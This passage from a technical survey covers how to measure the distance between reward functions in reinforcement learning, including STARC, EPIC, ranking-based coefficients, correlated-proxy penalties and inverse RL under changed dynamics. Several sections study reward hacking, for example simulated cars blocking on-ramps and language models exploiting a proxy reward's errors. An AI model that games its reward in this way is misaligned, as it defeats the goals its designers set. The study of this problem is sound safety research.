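To see how much these differences matter, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of random rewards. For each pair, they moved from the first reward towards the second in 16 steps and compared the first with the reward at each step. This produced 49,152 comparisons, though the 16 from each pair are closely related. Without the steps, most distances would have been large, because two random rewards are nearly always close to a right angle to each other.

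They tested 223 measures, one of which was regret itself. The others combined a canonicalisation, a norm for removing scale and a norm for the distance. The results below are correlations with regret. The last two columns give the range for combinations that include a normalisation step:

| Canonicalisation | L2 norm for both steps | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | −0.048 | 0.633 |
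| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.052 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.095 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | −0.044 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.707 | 0.873 |

With the L2 norm, which EPIC and DARD normally use, VAL is clearly ahead of both. Using the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) for both steps raises VAL's correlation to 0.873, but its lead over DARD shrinks to 0.012 when each method uses its best norms. The highest correlation, 0.876, belongs to a measure that isn't a STARC metric, because it doesn't remove next-state redistribution. It weights each transition by its probability, which already reduces the influence of transitions that seldom or never happen. Nyanhongo and colleagues call the advantage over EPIC and DARD marginal, which seems fair for the best versions of each method.

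VAL's main strength in this test is its robustness to the choice of norm. A poor choice makes EPIC and DARD nearly useless, but no normalised version of VAL falls below 0.707. The spread from 0.707 to 0.873 also shows that the constants matter in practice, since all of these versions are equivalent in theory.

In this experiment, Skalse and colleagues measured how much is lost under each reward by using the other reward's optimal policy, then averaged the two losses instead of measuring worst-case regret. The test case would have low regret by this measure because both rewards have the same best policy. The experiment therefore shows that STARC metrics are good predictors of this average, which they were not designed to bound. How closely they follow worst-case regret in typical environments remains unknown from this experiment.

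### Estimates in larger environments

One can calculate a STARC distance exactly in a small environment. In a larger one, VAL needs an estimate of V^π, usually from a neural network, and samples of next states. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid resource-intensive training, and that estimating a value function can take about as many resources as learning a policy. The estimation does take substantial resources, but VAL only has to evaluate one fixed policy, not find a good one. Skalse and colleagues add that one can choose the policy, and even the environment in which to evaluate it, to make this easy.

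Accuracy is the more serious problem. Skalse and colleagues estimated distances in Reacher, the simulated arm that has to touch a target, where states and actions are continuous. They compared the true reward with four others, using VAL and the L2 norm:

| Compared reward | Estimated distance | Expected relation to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | equivalent, distance 0 |
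| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | similar |
| Random reward | 1.38 | at right angles, distance about 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | opposite, distance 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, which is enough for choosing among candidates. But if an equivalent reward gets a distance of 0.90, it is impossible to certify that any proxy is close. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute values. This explains why a distance of 0 was estimated as 0.90, but not why a distance of 2 was estimated as 1.71. Independent noise in the two estimated rewards would explain both errors, because it moves every pair of rewards closer to a right angle.

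### How complete the answer is

Skalse and colleagues describe their result as "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards. The uniqueness theorem supports this if we accept worst-case regret in a known environment as the standard, but it doesn't show that this is the right standard. They acknowledge that their notion of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive metrics.

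In the test case, the worst-case regret of 0.84 comes from an agent that moves from a mixture of A and B to C without any gain in proxy return. Training would normally move the mixture towards A instead, so 0.84 is far too pessimistic for a competent optimiser in a fixed environment. It is more reasonable if nobody knows how the agent will search or how far it will get.

The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions. The proofs need this assumption because they rely on all norms being equivalent up to constant factors, which is true when a reward is a finite list of numbers but not in continuous environments. There, two reasonable versions of STARC could differ by an arbitrarily large factor. One can still compute the distances in continuous environments, as in Reacher, but the theorems' guarantee no longer applies.

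Finally, the theory covers only a single agent. When several agents interact, the return of a policy depends on what the others do, so a reward no longer gives one fixed ranking of an agent's policies. Skalse and colleagues call the multi-agent setting an especially interesting direction for further work.

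## Agreement on sampled cases: correlation and ranking accuracy

STARC metrics compare two rewards as functions, so using them requires looking up the true reward of any step, which is rarely possible outside simulators. People usually have some recorded behaviour and opinions about it, and in practice they call two objectives close if both score or rank a sample of behaviour similarly.

### Correlating whole episodes

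The simplest test is to compute the returns of a sample of recorded episodes under both rewards and correlate the two sets of returns. Gleave and colleagues turned this correlation into a distance, the episode return correlation (ERC), using the same formula as EPIC. ERC needs no canonicalisation and very little computation.

Correlating returns works well if every episode begins in the same state, because shaping then shifts all returns equally. With random starting states, the shift varies between episodes. Suppose half the episodes start in a garage and half on the street, and each has a true return of 0 or 1 with equal probability, wherever it starts. Shaping with a potential Φ of 10 in the garage and 0 on the street lowers the return of every garage episode by 10. The shaped reward is equivalent to the original, but the correlation between their returns is only 0.10.

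Correlation can just as easily make opposite objectives look similar. If someone shapes both the original reward and its negative in this way, the returns have a correlation of 0.98, because nearly all the variation in both comes from the starting place.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues avoid pooling returns from different starts by comparing courses of events in pairs. A person says which of the two is better, or that they are equally good, and the returns under the reward give a second ranking of the same pair. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree, using a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

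(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1.

Positive scaling never changes the measure. For tasks that never end, Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping is guaranteed to leave it unchanged if and only if the two members of each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Different pairs can still start in different places, such as one in the garage and another on the street, although that difference would be enough for shaping to change ERC.

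In the parked car example, a cautious owner might rank a safe arrival first, then staying parked, then a drive with a 10% risk of crashing, then a certain crash. The reward puts the risky drive (worth 4) above staying parked (worth 0) but agrees with the owner on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. This is fairly high, even though the reward misranks the only two options this agent ever chooses between, driving and staying parked.

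The coefficient counts pairs and ignores how much is at stake in each. With the three outcomes A, B and C, whose true values are 1, 0.6 and 0, this has odd results:

| Proxy values of A, B, C | Coefficient | Largest regret of a best policy | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.01, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0, 0.6 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.46 |

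The test case and the proxy that swaps A and B get the same score, since each puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order. The proxy in the top row gets a perfect score although it badly undervalues B. It rates a gamble with a 2% chance of A and a 98% chance of C above getting B for certain, and taking that gamble would lose 0.58. Asking people to rank some gambles as well as plain outcomes would reveal the error. The coefficient can include such gambles, like the risky drive in the car example.

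### Ranking behaviour instead of training agents

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, give two reasons not to evaluate a proxy by training an agent on it and observing what the agent does. The first is computation. Their tasks include pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing, where episodes are long and the states continuous, so training any policy takes a lot of computation and finding an optimal one is infeasible. They also argue that training reveals less, because it tests only the behaviour the proxy ranks highest, whereas a large and diverse sample tests the proxy's whole ranking. Muslimani and colleagues add that designers who repeatedly train agents and adjust the reward can overfit it to one learning algorithm or one version of the environment.

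The ranking can be short. In a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 trajectories (recorded sequences of events) correlated highly with coefficients from 1,200.

The second reason holds only if the sample is diverse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took 500 trajectories from successive stages of training an agent on the true reward, so the behaviour ranges from clumsy to skilled but always comes from an agent pursuing the right goal. An agent trained on a faulty reward might do things that appear in none of the 500, and an error like that of the Mirage reward could go unnoticed. Muslimani and colleagues use a better sample, taken from agents partly trained on several different rewards.

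Two small user studies suggest that the coefficient helps designers. In the first, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the grid world. They picked the reward that trained better policies in 65% of choices when they saw only the rewards, and in 93% when they also saw the coefficients. They also reported less mental effort with the coefficients. However, the ranking behind the coefficients came from the task's own score, so the study covers only the case where the "expert" is perfectly consistent.

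In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task. They tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, guided by a person's choices between pairs of video clips. All 11 saw each clip's return under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

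The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but one more success in the second group would have changed the result considerably. That group's average of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.20, which with five people is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did.

Tuning took dozens of attempts even with the coefficient, so the same study also trains rewards to maximise it. The coefficient changes only in jumps, when a pair changes order, so it has no useful gradient for training. The study replaces each pair's contribution with tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ is the return of the trajectory the person preferred and G₂ is the return of the other. This function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the result approaches the original coefficient as α grows. On three simulated tasks, including the lunar lander, rewards trained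 this way did at least as well as those trained with the usual loss function.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, define success as agreement on a sample. They ask people to rate trajectories as, for example, bad, neutral or good, and count a reward as acceptable if it gives every higher-rated trajectory in the data a higher return than every lower-rated one. They prove that, under idealised assumptions such as noise-free ratings, their training method accepts exactly these rewards. The definition does not restrict an acceptable reward outside the data.

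### When the sample misses the disagreement

Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of sampled pairs that the proxy puts in the right order. Without ties, Kendall's tau equals twice this accuracy minus 1, so the two measures contain the same information. If all three pairs are equally common, the proxy's accuracy in the test case is two thirds.

Now suppose the pairs come from an agent that chooses A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each. Among pairs of different outcomes, only about one in 200 compares B with C, so the accuracy is 99.5%. A test with 100 such pairs has a 60% chance of containing no B–C comparison, in which case the proxy gets a perfect score. As the agent improves, the accuracy approaches 1, even though the proxy still ranks B and C incorrectly.

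Correlation does a little better here, staying below 0.69 however rare B and C become, because it takes into account the sizes of the gaps, which ranking accuracy ignores. The proxy puts B one point below A when the true gap is 0.4, and comparisons with A are enough to reveal that error.

### Correlation under a reference policy

Because the result depends so heavily on the sample, the definition can include the sample. *Correlated Proxies* starts from how people choose proxies. They imagine typical behaviour and pick something that correlates with success in that setting. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive roughly as they do now.

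A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward, for some r above 0, if the two have a correlation of r over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The proxy may be wrong by any amount outside those states and actions, whereas a uniform bound would limit the error everywhere. The definition also suits learned rewards, because a reward model that predicts well on fresh samples of the reference policy's behaviour will be well correlated with the true reward.

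The reference policy also provides a threshold for failure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy. In a traffic simulator where the agent controls a few autonomous cars, maximising average speed leads those cars to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. This counts as hacking because the true return falls far below that of ordinary driving. A policy that beats the reference policy does not count as hacking, even if it falls well short of the optimum.

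Optimisation breaks the correlation by leading the agent to places the reference policy rarely visits, so the remedy is to penalise such departures. Write μ(s, a) for the share of its time (with discounting) that a policy π spends taking action a in state s, and μ₀(s, a) for the reference policy π₀. The penalty uses the χ² divergence

χ² = E_μ[μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1]

which is zero if the two policies spend their time in the same way. If the new policy spends half its time on something that takes up 1% of the reference policy's time, that alone contributes about 25. If it does anything that the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite.

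*Correlated Proxies* proves that

[J(π) − J(π₀)]/σ ≥ (1/r) · { [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀)]/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²) }

Here σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, and the returns are per-step averages. If the proxy return rises by more than the penalty, the true return must rise too. The penalty is zero when the correlation is perfect.

If the reference policy in the test case chooses at random, its true return is 0.53 and the correlation is 0.29. The best policy, always choosing A, raises the true return by 0.47. The formula guarantees only that the return won't fall by more than 0.31, so the theorem cannot certify that this policy is an improvement.

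The experiments compare the χ² penalty on visits with the penalty commonly used for language models, the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. In four of the five tasks, it matters whether the penalty applies to actions or visits. For example, a policy that gives diabetic patients slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range, which a penalty on visits would detect. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing visits, so the only remaining choice is between KL and χ². The χ² divergence grows much faster than KL for behaviour that the reference policy makes very unlikely.

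These are the median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
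| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking, even though all five correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. The χ² penalty on visits prevented hacking in all five cases, but its gains varied. It achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose task, and 11% in the pandemic task, where the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.

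The table makes all the penalties look better than they would in a real application, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each, and nobody could do that in practice. The theorem gives a recommended strength, σ̂√(1 − r²), but r is also unknown without the true reward.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the unknown true reward as an adversary. They look for the policy with the highest return under the least favourable reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Writing x for the rise in proxy return, [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀)]/σ̂, they find that in the worst case the true return changes by

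r·x − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − x²)

again in units of σ. The penalty is smaller than before because it no longer counts the part of the departure that raises the proxy return.

In the test case, if the reference policy stays random and the mean and standard deviation of the true reward are fixed, the adversary can choose between exactly two sets of true values that have a correlation of 0.29 with the proxy. The original set gives A, B and C values of 1, 0.6 and 0. The other gives them values of about 0.34, 0.16 and 1.11, which makes C the best outcome and makes always choosing A worse than choosing at random. Someone who knows only the proxy and the correlation can't tell which set is right, so no valid bound could have certified always choosing A.

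The max–min policy chooses A 62.5% of the time and C 37.5%. Its true return is 0.625 under either set of values, a guaranteed gain of 0.09 over choosing at random. The bound in *Correlated Proxies* guarantees a gain of 0.05 for the same policy. If the original values are the right ones, the max–min policy returns 0.375 less than always choosing A, which would return 1.

Liu and colleagues tested their max–min method on the same five tasks. As expected, its policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier penalty, because the method optimises worst-case return. More usefully, their returns under the true reward remained competitive. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the researchers also drew 1,000 random rewards at each of several correlation levels. At most levels, the max–min policies' returns were higher on average and varied less.

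Part of the improvement comes from estimating the ratio μ/μ₀ more accurately. Both methods train a network to estimate it, but the original implementation updated the network too seldom, so policies still reached places the reference policy never visits. Training the network more thoroughly made the earlier method more robust as well. In those unvisited places, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, so the worst case has no lower bound. Liu and colleagues exclude trajectories that go there from their worst-case scores and report separately how often they occur. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values for each task and chose ones between 0.3 and 0.9.

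### Accurate reward models that teach badly

Ranking accuracy is the standard measure for language models. A benchmark supplies prompts with better and worse answers, and accuracy is how often the reward model scores the better answer higher. Several experiments have found that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily train a better language model.

Razin, Wang and colleagues explain part of the discrepancy in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). In policy gradient training, a language model learns from differences between the scores of answers it is likely to write. If those answers all get nearly the same score, the model has almost nothing to learn from, even if their order is perfect. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 put two answers in the same order as scores of 0.1 and 0.9, but the model learns much more slowly from them.

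Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the language model's own answers. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrong can be fast. The inaccurate model makes training fast because it scores one good answer far above all the others, whose order hardly matters.

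They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a strong existing reward model playing the part of the true reward. Five proxies learned from different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a public dataset. A sixth kept the true reward's ranking but squeezed the scores together. All rewards had the same overall scale:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on own answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
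|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the proxies raised it more than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

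The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because it comes from a handful of rewards, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate but to make training slow. Variance affects how quickly training moves, but accuracy affects whether it moves in the right direction and matters more as training continues. With the proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the language model began to exploit their errors.

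The result is a problem for every distance that ignores scale. Multiplying a reward by a small positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies, but it does change how far training gets with a fixed learning rate and a limited budget. The variance also depends on the language model, so the same reward model can work well for training one language model and badly for another. Razin and colleagues also found that the best choice among publicly available reward models differed between language models.

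### Benchmarks and two uses of a reward model

How useful a benchmark score is depends on what the reward model is for. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy and mathematics. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. They then checked whether the scores predict success in two applications.

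In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers picked from 16 candidates. Theory would suggest a strong correlation, because best-of-N uses only the ranking, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The language model also doesn't change, so the reward model keeps scoring the same kind of answer.

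The other application is reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Low benchmark scores predicted poor results to some extent. But reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to similar performance, roughly 60 on the nine tasks.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did clearly worse than that. They had a different lineage from the language model they were training, or had learned from different prompts. These included reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though it shares a base model with Tulu 3. Malik and colleagues therefore advise that developers who plan to use reinforcement learning apply a top reward model's recipe to their own language model, rather than download the top reward model itself.

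### Counting only harmful errors

Ranking accuracy treats every misranked pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that many of these errors are harmless for policy gradient training and some even help. Errors about very improbable answers are harmless. Errors about answers that score below the language model's current average are usually harmless too, because training moves probability away from those answers anyway.

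The helpful errors involve mediocre answers. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the language model is much more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one. Training on the true reward first concentrates nearly all the probability on the mediocre answer. Progress then stalls because the model writes the best answer too rarely for it to have much effect on training. Training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 prevents this concentration and can reach the best answer much sooner.

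Something similar happened when the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier for the model, giving it half the reward for following either one could lead it to learn only the easy one. Rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it both.

These findings suggest a different way to count errors. Harm-aware accuracy does not count a misranked example as an error if the proxy scores all the worse answers below the policy's average proxy score. In the test case, suppose the policy chooses at random, so its average proxy score is 0.53. The proxy gives C 0.6, which is above the average, so ranking C over B still counts as an error and the accuracy remains two thirds. Once the policy chooses A 90% of the time, the average is about 0.93, the error no longer counts, and the accuracy is 1. Ignoring the error is reasonable for predicting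 the rest of this training run, because the policy will keep moving towards A. However, a perfect score no longer implies that the proxy ranks the sample correctly.

The researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the gain in true reward, again measured by another reward model, with the accuracy scores. The harm-aware version usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable answers didn't consistently help, so the reward models' errors on answers the language model would rarely write are probably not the main reason for the weak correlation.

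## When the environment changes

A sample of behaviour or a training run comes from one environment. An agent may later start in different states, face different dynamics (a different transition function) or act under a different discount rate. Whether two close objectives stay close after such a change can depend on the distance measure.

### Removing outcome A

In the test case, if A becomes unavailable, the agent picks C instead of B and loses 0.6, which is everything still at stake. Here are the earlier measures before and after the change:

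| Measure | With A | Without A |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in value | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Largest difference in optimality gap | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Regret of the proxy's best policy | 0 | 0.6 |
| EPIC distance, equal weights | 0.60 | 1 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.84 | 1 |
| STARC distance (L2, from 0 to 2) | 1.19 | 2 |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | 0.33 | −1 |

Only the regret of the best policy gave a perfect score while A was available. Ranking accuracy could also have misled people, since on pairs from an agent that chose A 98% of the time, it drops from 99.5% to 0 once A is unavailable. The largest difference stays the same because the values of B and C haven't changed. The EPIC distance depends on the coverage distribution the evaluator chooses. It stays at 0.60 if the distribution still includes A, but becomes 1 if the distribution contains only B and C.

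Worst-case regret rises only because it is measured as a share of what is at stake, which has shrunk. In absolute terms, it falls from 0.84 to 0.6. Removing an option creates no new policies, since the agent could already have limited itself to B and C. Two rewards that rank all policies the same way therefore still do so after an option is removed. But two rewards that agree only on which policies are best may then disagree.

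### New starting states

Two rewards that order all policies the same way also still agree under any new distribution of starting states. This follows from a theorem that Skalse and Abate prove for environments where the agent can reach every state. The theorem states that two rewards have the same policy ordering exactly when they differ by shaping, positive scaling and next-state redistribution. The definitions of these changes involve the transition function and the discount rate, but not the starting states.

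If the agent could not reach some states during training, there is no such guarantee. Skalse and colleagues point out that the learned reward for those states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its built-in preference for some explanations over others.

Approximate agreement is more fragile. In an earlier example, a car started on an icy road one morning in a thousand, and the proxy reversed the true reward on ice. The worst-case regret was only 0.002. If the car moves to a town where every morning is icy, the worst-case regret is 1, although neither the rewards nor the dynamics have changed. ε-value alignment avoids this problem because it covers every starting state.

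### New dynamics

Even if two objectives rank all policies identically in one environment, they may rank them differently when the dynamics change. The earlier proxy, which gives 0 for arriving and 40 for crashing, has the same average as the true reward on the dry road but not on the icy one.

The same construction can produce any average on the new road. Let p be the probability of arriving in training and q the probability after the change. Suppose the proxy should average m in training, like the true reward, but some arbitrary number X afterwards. If p and q differ, the following values achieve this:

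- for arriving, m + (1 − p)(m − X)/(p − q)
- for crashing, m − p(m − X)/(p − q)

With p = 0.9, q = 0.8, m = 4 and X = 8, these are the 0 and 40 of the proxy above.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any true reward, any two transition functions, and any choice of target value for each state and action. Some next-state redistribution of the true reward is equivalent to it under the old dynamics, but averages exactly the target value under the new dynamics wherever the two transition functions differ. If all next-state redistributions of a reward fit the training data equally well, and the dynamics change for enough states and actions, the data puts almost no constraint on how the learned reward ranks policies after deployment. A common case is an agent that learns in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real ones.

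This covers a lot of data, including anything computable from the expected return of each action, such as optimal behaviour and softly rational behaviour.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the dynamics change for even one action in one state, the rewards consistent with the old behaviour include some that are at distance 1 from each other under the new dynamics, the maximum on a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 1. This happens because redistribution can make the rewards for that action enormous. Maximising the return then depends almost entirely on taking the action as often as possible under one candidate reward, and on avoiding it under another.

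The same work gives a less contrived example. An agent moves on a slippery grid, where trying to go right moves it right, or diagonally up-right or down-right, with equal probability. The other directions work similarly, and the edges wrap around. One reward might give 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another might give −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. If the grid stops being slippery, an agent maximizing the first reward goes right, while one maximizing the second goes left.

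How worrying this is depends on the size of the change. Suppose the risk of a crash rises only from 10% to 11%. Driving is then worth 3.4 under the true reward, which is still better than staying parked. A proxy that gives 144 for arriving and −1,256 for crashing averages 4 at the old risk but −10 at the new one, so the agent stays parked. But if all rewards must lie between −50 and 50, a proxy that averages 4 at the old risk must average between 3 and 5 at the new one, and the agent still drives. A small change in the dynamics is therefore worrying only if extreme rewards are allowed, while a large change, like the one on the grid, is worrying even with ordinary rewards.

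### Narrowing the ambiguity

Some data does distinguish between next-state redistributions. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares complete courses of events and makes mistakes more often when the returns are close. If the comparisons are unlimited and the mistakes follow an exactly known formula, the data determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes to the values of steps the agent cannot reach. This works because someone who compares a safe arrival with a crash judges where each drive ended, not the average over all drives. The learned reward would carry over to the icy road, where the same steps are possible, but not to steps that were impossible in training.

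Watching behaviour in more than one environment also helps. If x is the reward for arriving and y the reward for crashing, a driver who values driving at 4 on the dry road and −2 on the icy one gives an observer two equations:

0.9x + 0.1y = 4
0.8x + 0.2y = −2

The only solution is x = 10 and y = −50. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity in a broader setting.

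Another idea is to allow only rewards that depend on the state and the action, not on the next state. This restriction alone rules out next-state redistribution, so the theorem about new dynamics no longer applies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that this helps only if the true reward has that form.

Even then, behaviour over several steps can leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose a traveller can stay at home, for a reward of 0, or board a ferry to an island. Boarding has a reward of −4, and being on the island has a reward of 10. The ferry reaches the island half the time and otherwise turns back, which ends the trip. Ignoring discounting, boarding is worth −4 + 5 = 1 on average. Another reward function gives 6 for boarding and −10 for being on the island, so boarding is again worth 6 − 5 = 1. If the ferry becomes fully reliable, boarding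 is worth 6 under the true reward and −4 under the other. Both rewards depend only on states and actions, but they give boarding the same value only when the ferry arrives half the time.

### Comparing policies without knowing the reward

This ambiguity does no harm in the old environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that an observer can compare any two policies without finding the true reward, as long as the dynamics and the discount rate stay the same and the observed agent is softly rational. If the observer uses the logarithm of the probability of each action as its reward, every difference in expected return between policies is the same as under the true reward.

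In the ferry example, a softly rational traveller with β = 1 boards 73% of the time and stays at home 27%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.31 and −1.31, so boarding is ahead by 1, which is correct. The island gets a reward of 0 because the only action there has probability 1.

Now suppose the ferry gets through only one time in five. Boarding is actually worth −4 + 2 = −2, but calculating from the logarithms still puts it ahead by 1. The 2025 paper therefore lists new dynamics and new discount rates among the questions that require the exact reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the same identity to derive confidence intervals for policy comparisons from limited data.

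In both works, the observer can recover a unique reward by adding a normalisation, such as a known reward for one action in every state. In the example, an observer who knows that the island is worth 10 can work out that boarding has a reward of −4. Wrongly assuming that the island is worth 0 gives boarding a reward of 1 and leads to the same mistake when the ferry becomes less reliable. A normalisation always yields a single answer, but the observer cannot confirm from the behaviour alone that it is the right one.

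### A new discount rate

Potential shaping is harmless only at the discount rate it was designed for. Suppose an agent can go straight to a shop or go through town, and the route through town is truly better by 1. A shaped reward adds 90 for reaching the town and subtracts 100 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, these cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With γ = 0.95, they add up to −5, so if the true advantage is still 1, the direct route now looks better by 4.

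*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this problem arises in every environment where actions affect what happens next. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour at one discount rate can be the maximum distance apart at another. As with new dynamics, a small change in the discount rate does much damage only if the shaping terms are large. If γ changed from 0.9 to 0.901, the amount subtracted on the second step would have to exceed 1,000, rather than 100, to reverse the choice.

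EPIC also depends on the discount rate γ, which appears in its canonicalisation. An EPIC distance of zero guarantees that two rewards have the same optimal policies under every transition function, but only at the discount rate used to compute the distance. In tasks that never end, of the reward changes that EPIC ignores, only positive scaling and adding a constant to every step preserve the optimal policies at every discount rate. A uniform bound on the difference between the two rewards at each step still holds when the dynamics or discount rate change, although the regret it allows grows as γ approaches 1.

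People may not have a single discount rate. Behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, so their impatience is greatest over short delays. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate find that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information about the reward to identify even the correct optimal policy.

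### Slightly wrong assumptions

The environment can also differ from the one assumed during learning. Inferring a reward from behaviour requires assumptions about the dynamics and discount rate behind that behaviour, and those assumptions are never exactly right. For example, published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a learner's model of behaviour ε-robust to a mistake if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one, again on the version of STARC that runs from 0 to 1. If the learner has the discount rate or the transition function even slightly wrong, the usual models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. A constant reward is exactly 0.5 away from every reward under which some policies are better than others, so the learner's guarantee is no better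 than if it had ignored the behaviour and guessed a constant reward.

The figure of 0.5 follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose a person has a discount rate of 0.91 and the learner assumes 0.9. Two possible true rewards can lead to identical behaviour at 0.91 but be a distance of 1 apart when measured at 0.9. The learner sees the same behaviour in both cases and so learns the same reward, which must be at least 0.5 away from at least one of the true rewards.

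Some mistakes do less damage. A learner can be completely wrong about β, which measures how reliably a softly rational person chooses the better action, and still recover the correct policy ordering, because an error in β only rescales the learned reward.

These are worst-case results. A single pair of rewards is enough to rule out robustness, so the theorems don't show that a small mistake usually has a large effect. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the set of possible rewards, or asking only for a high probability of success, might give better guarantees. Some evidence also suggests that typical cases are less extreme. In experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021, wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but making the models more accurate could reduce those errors.

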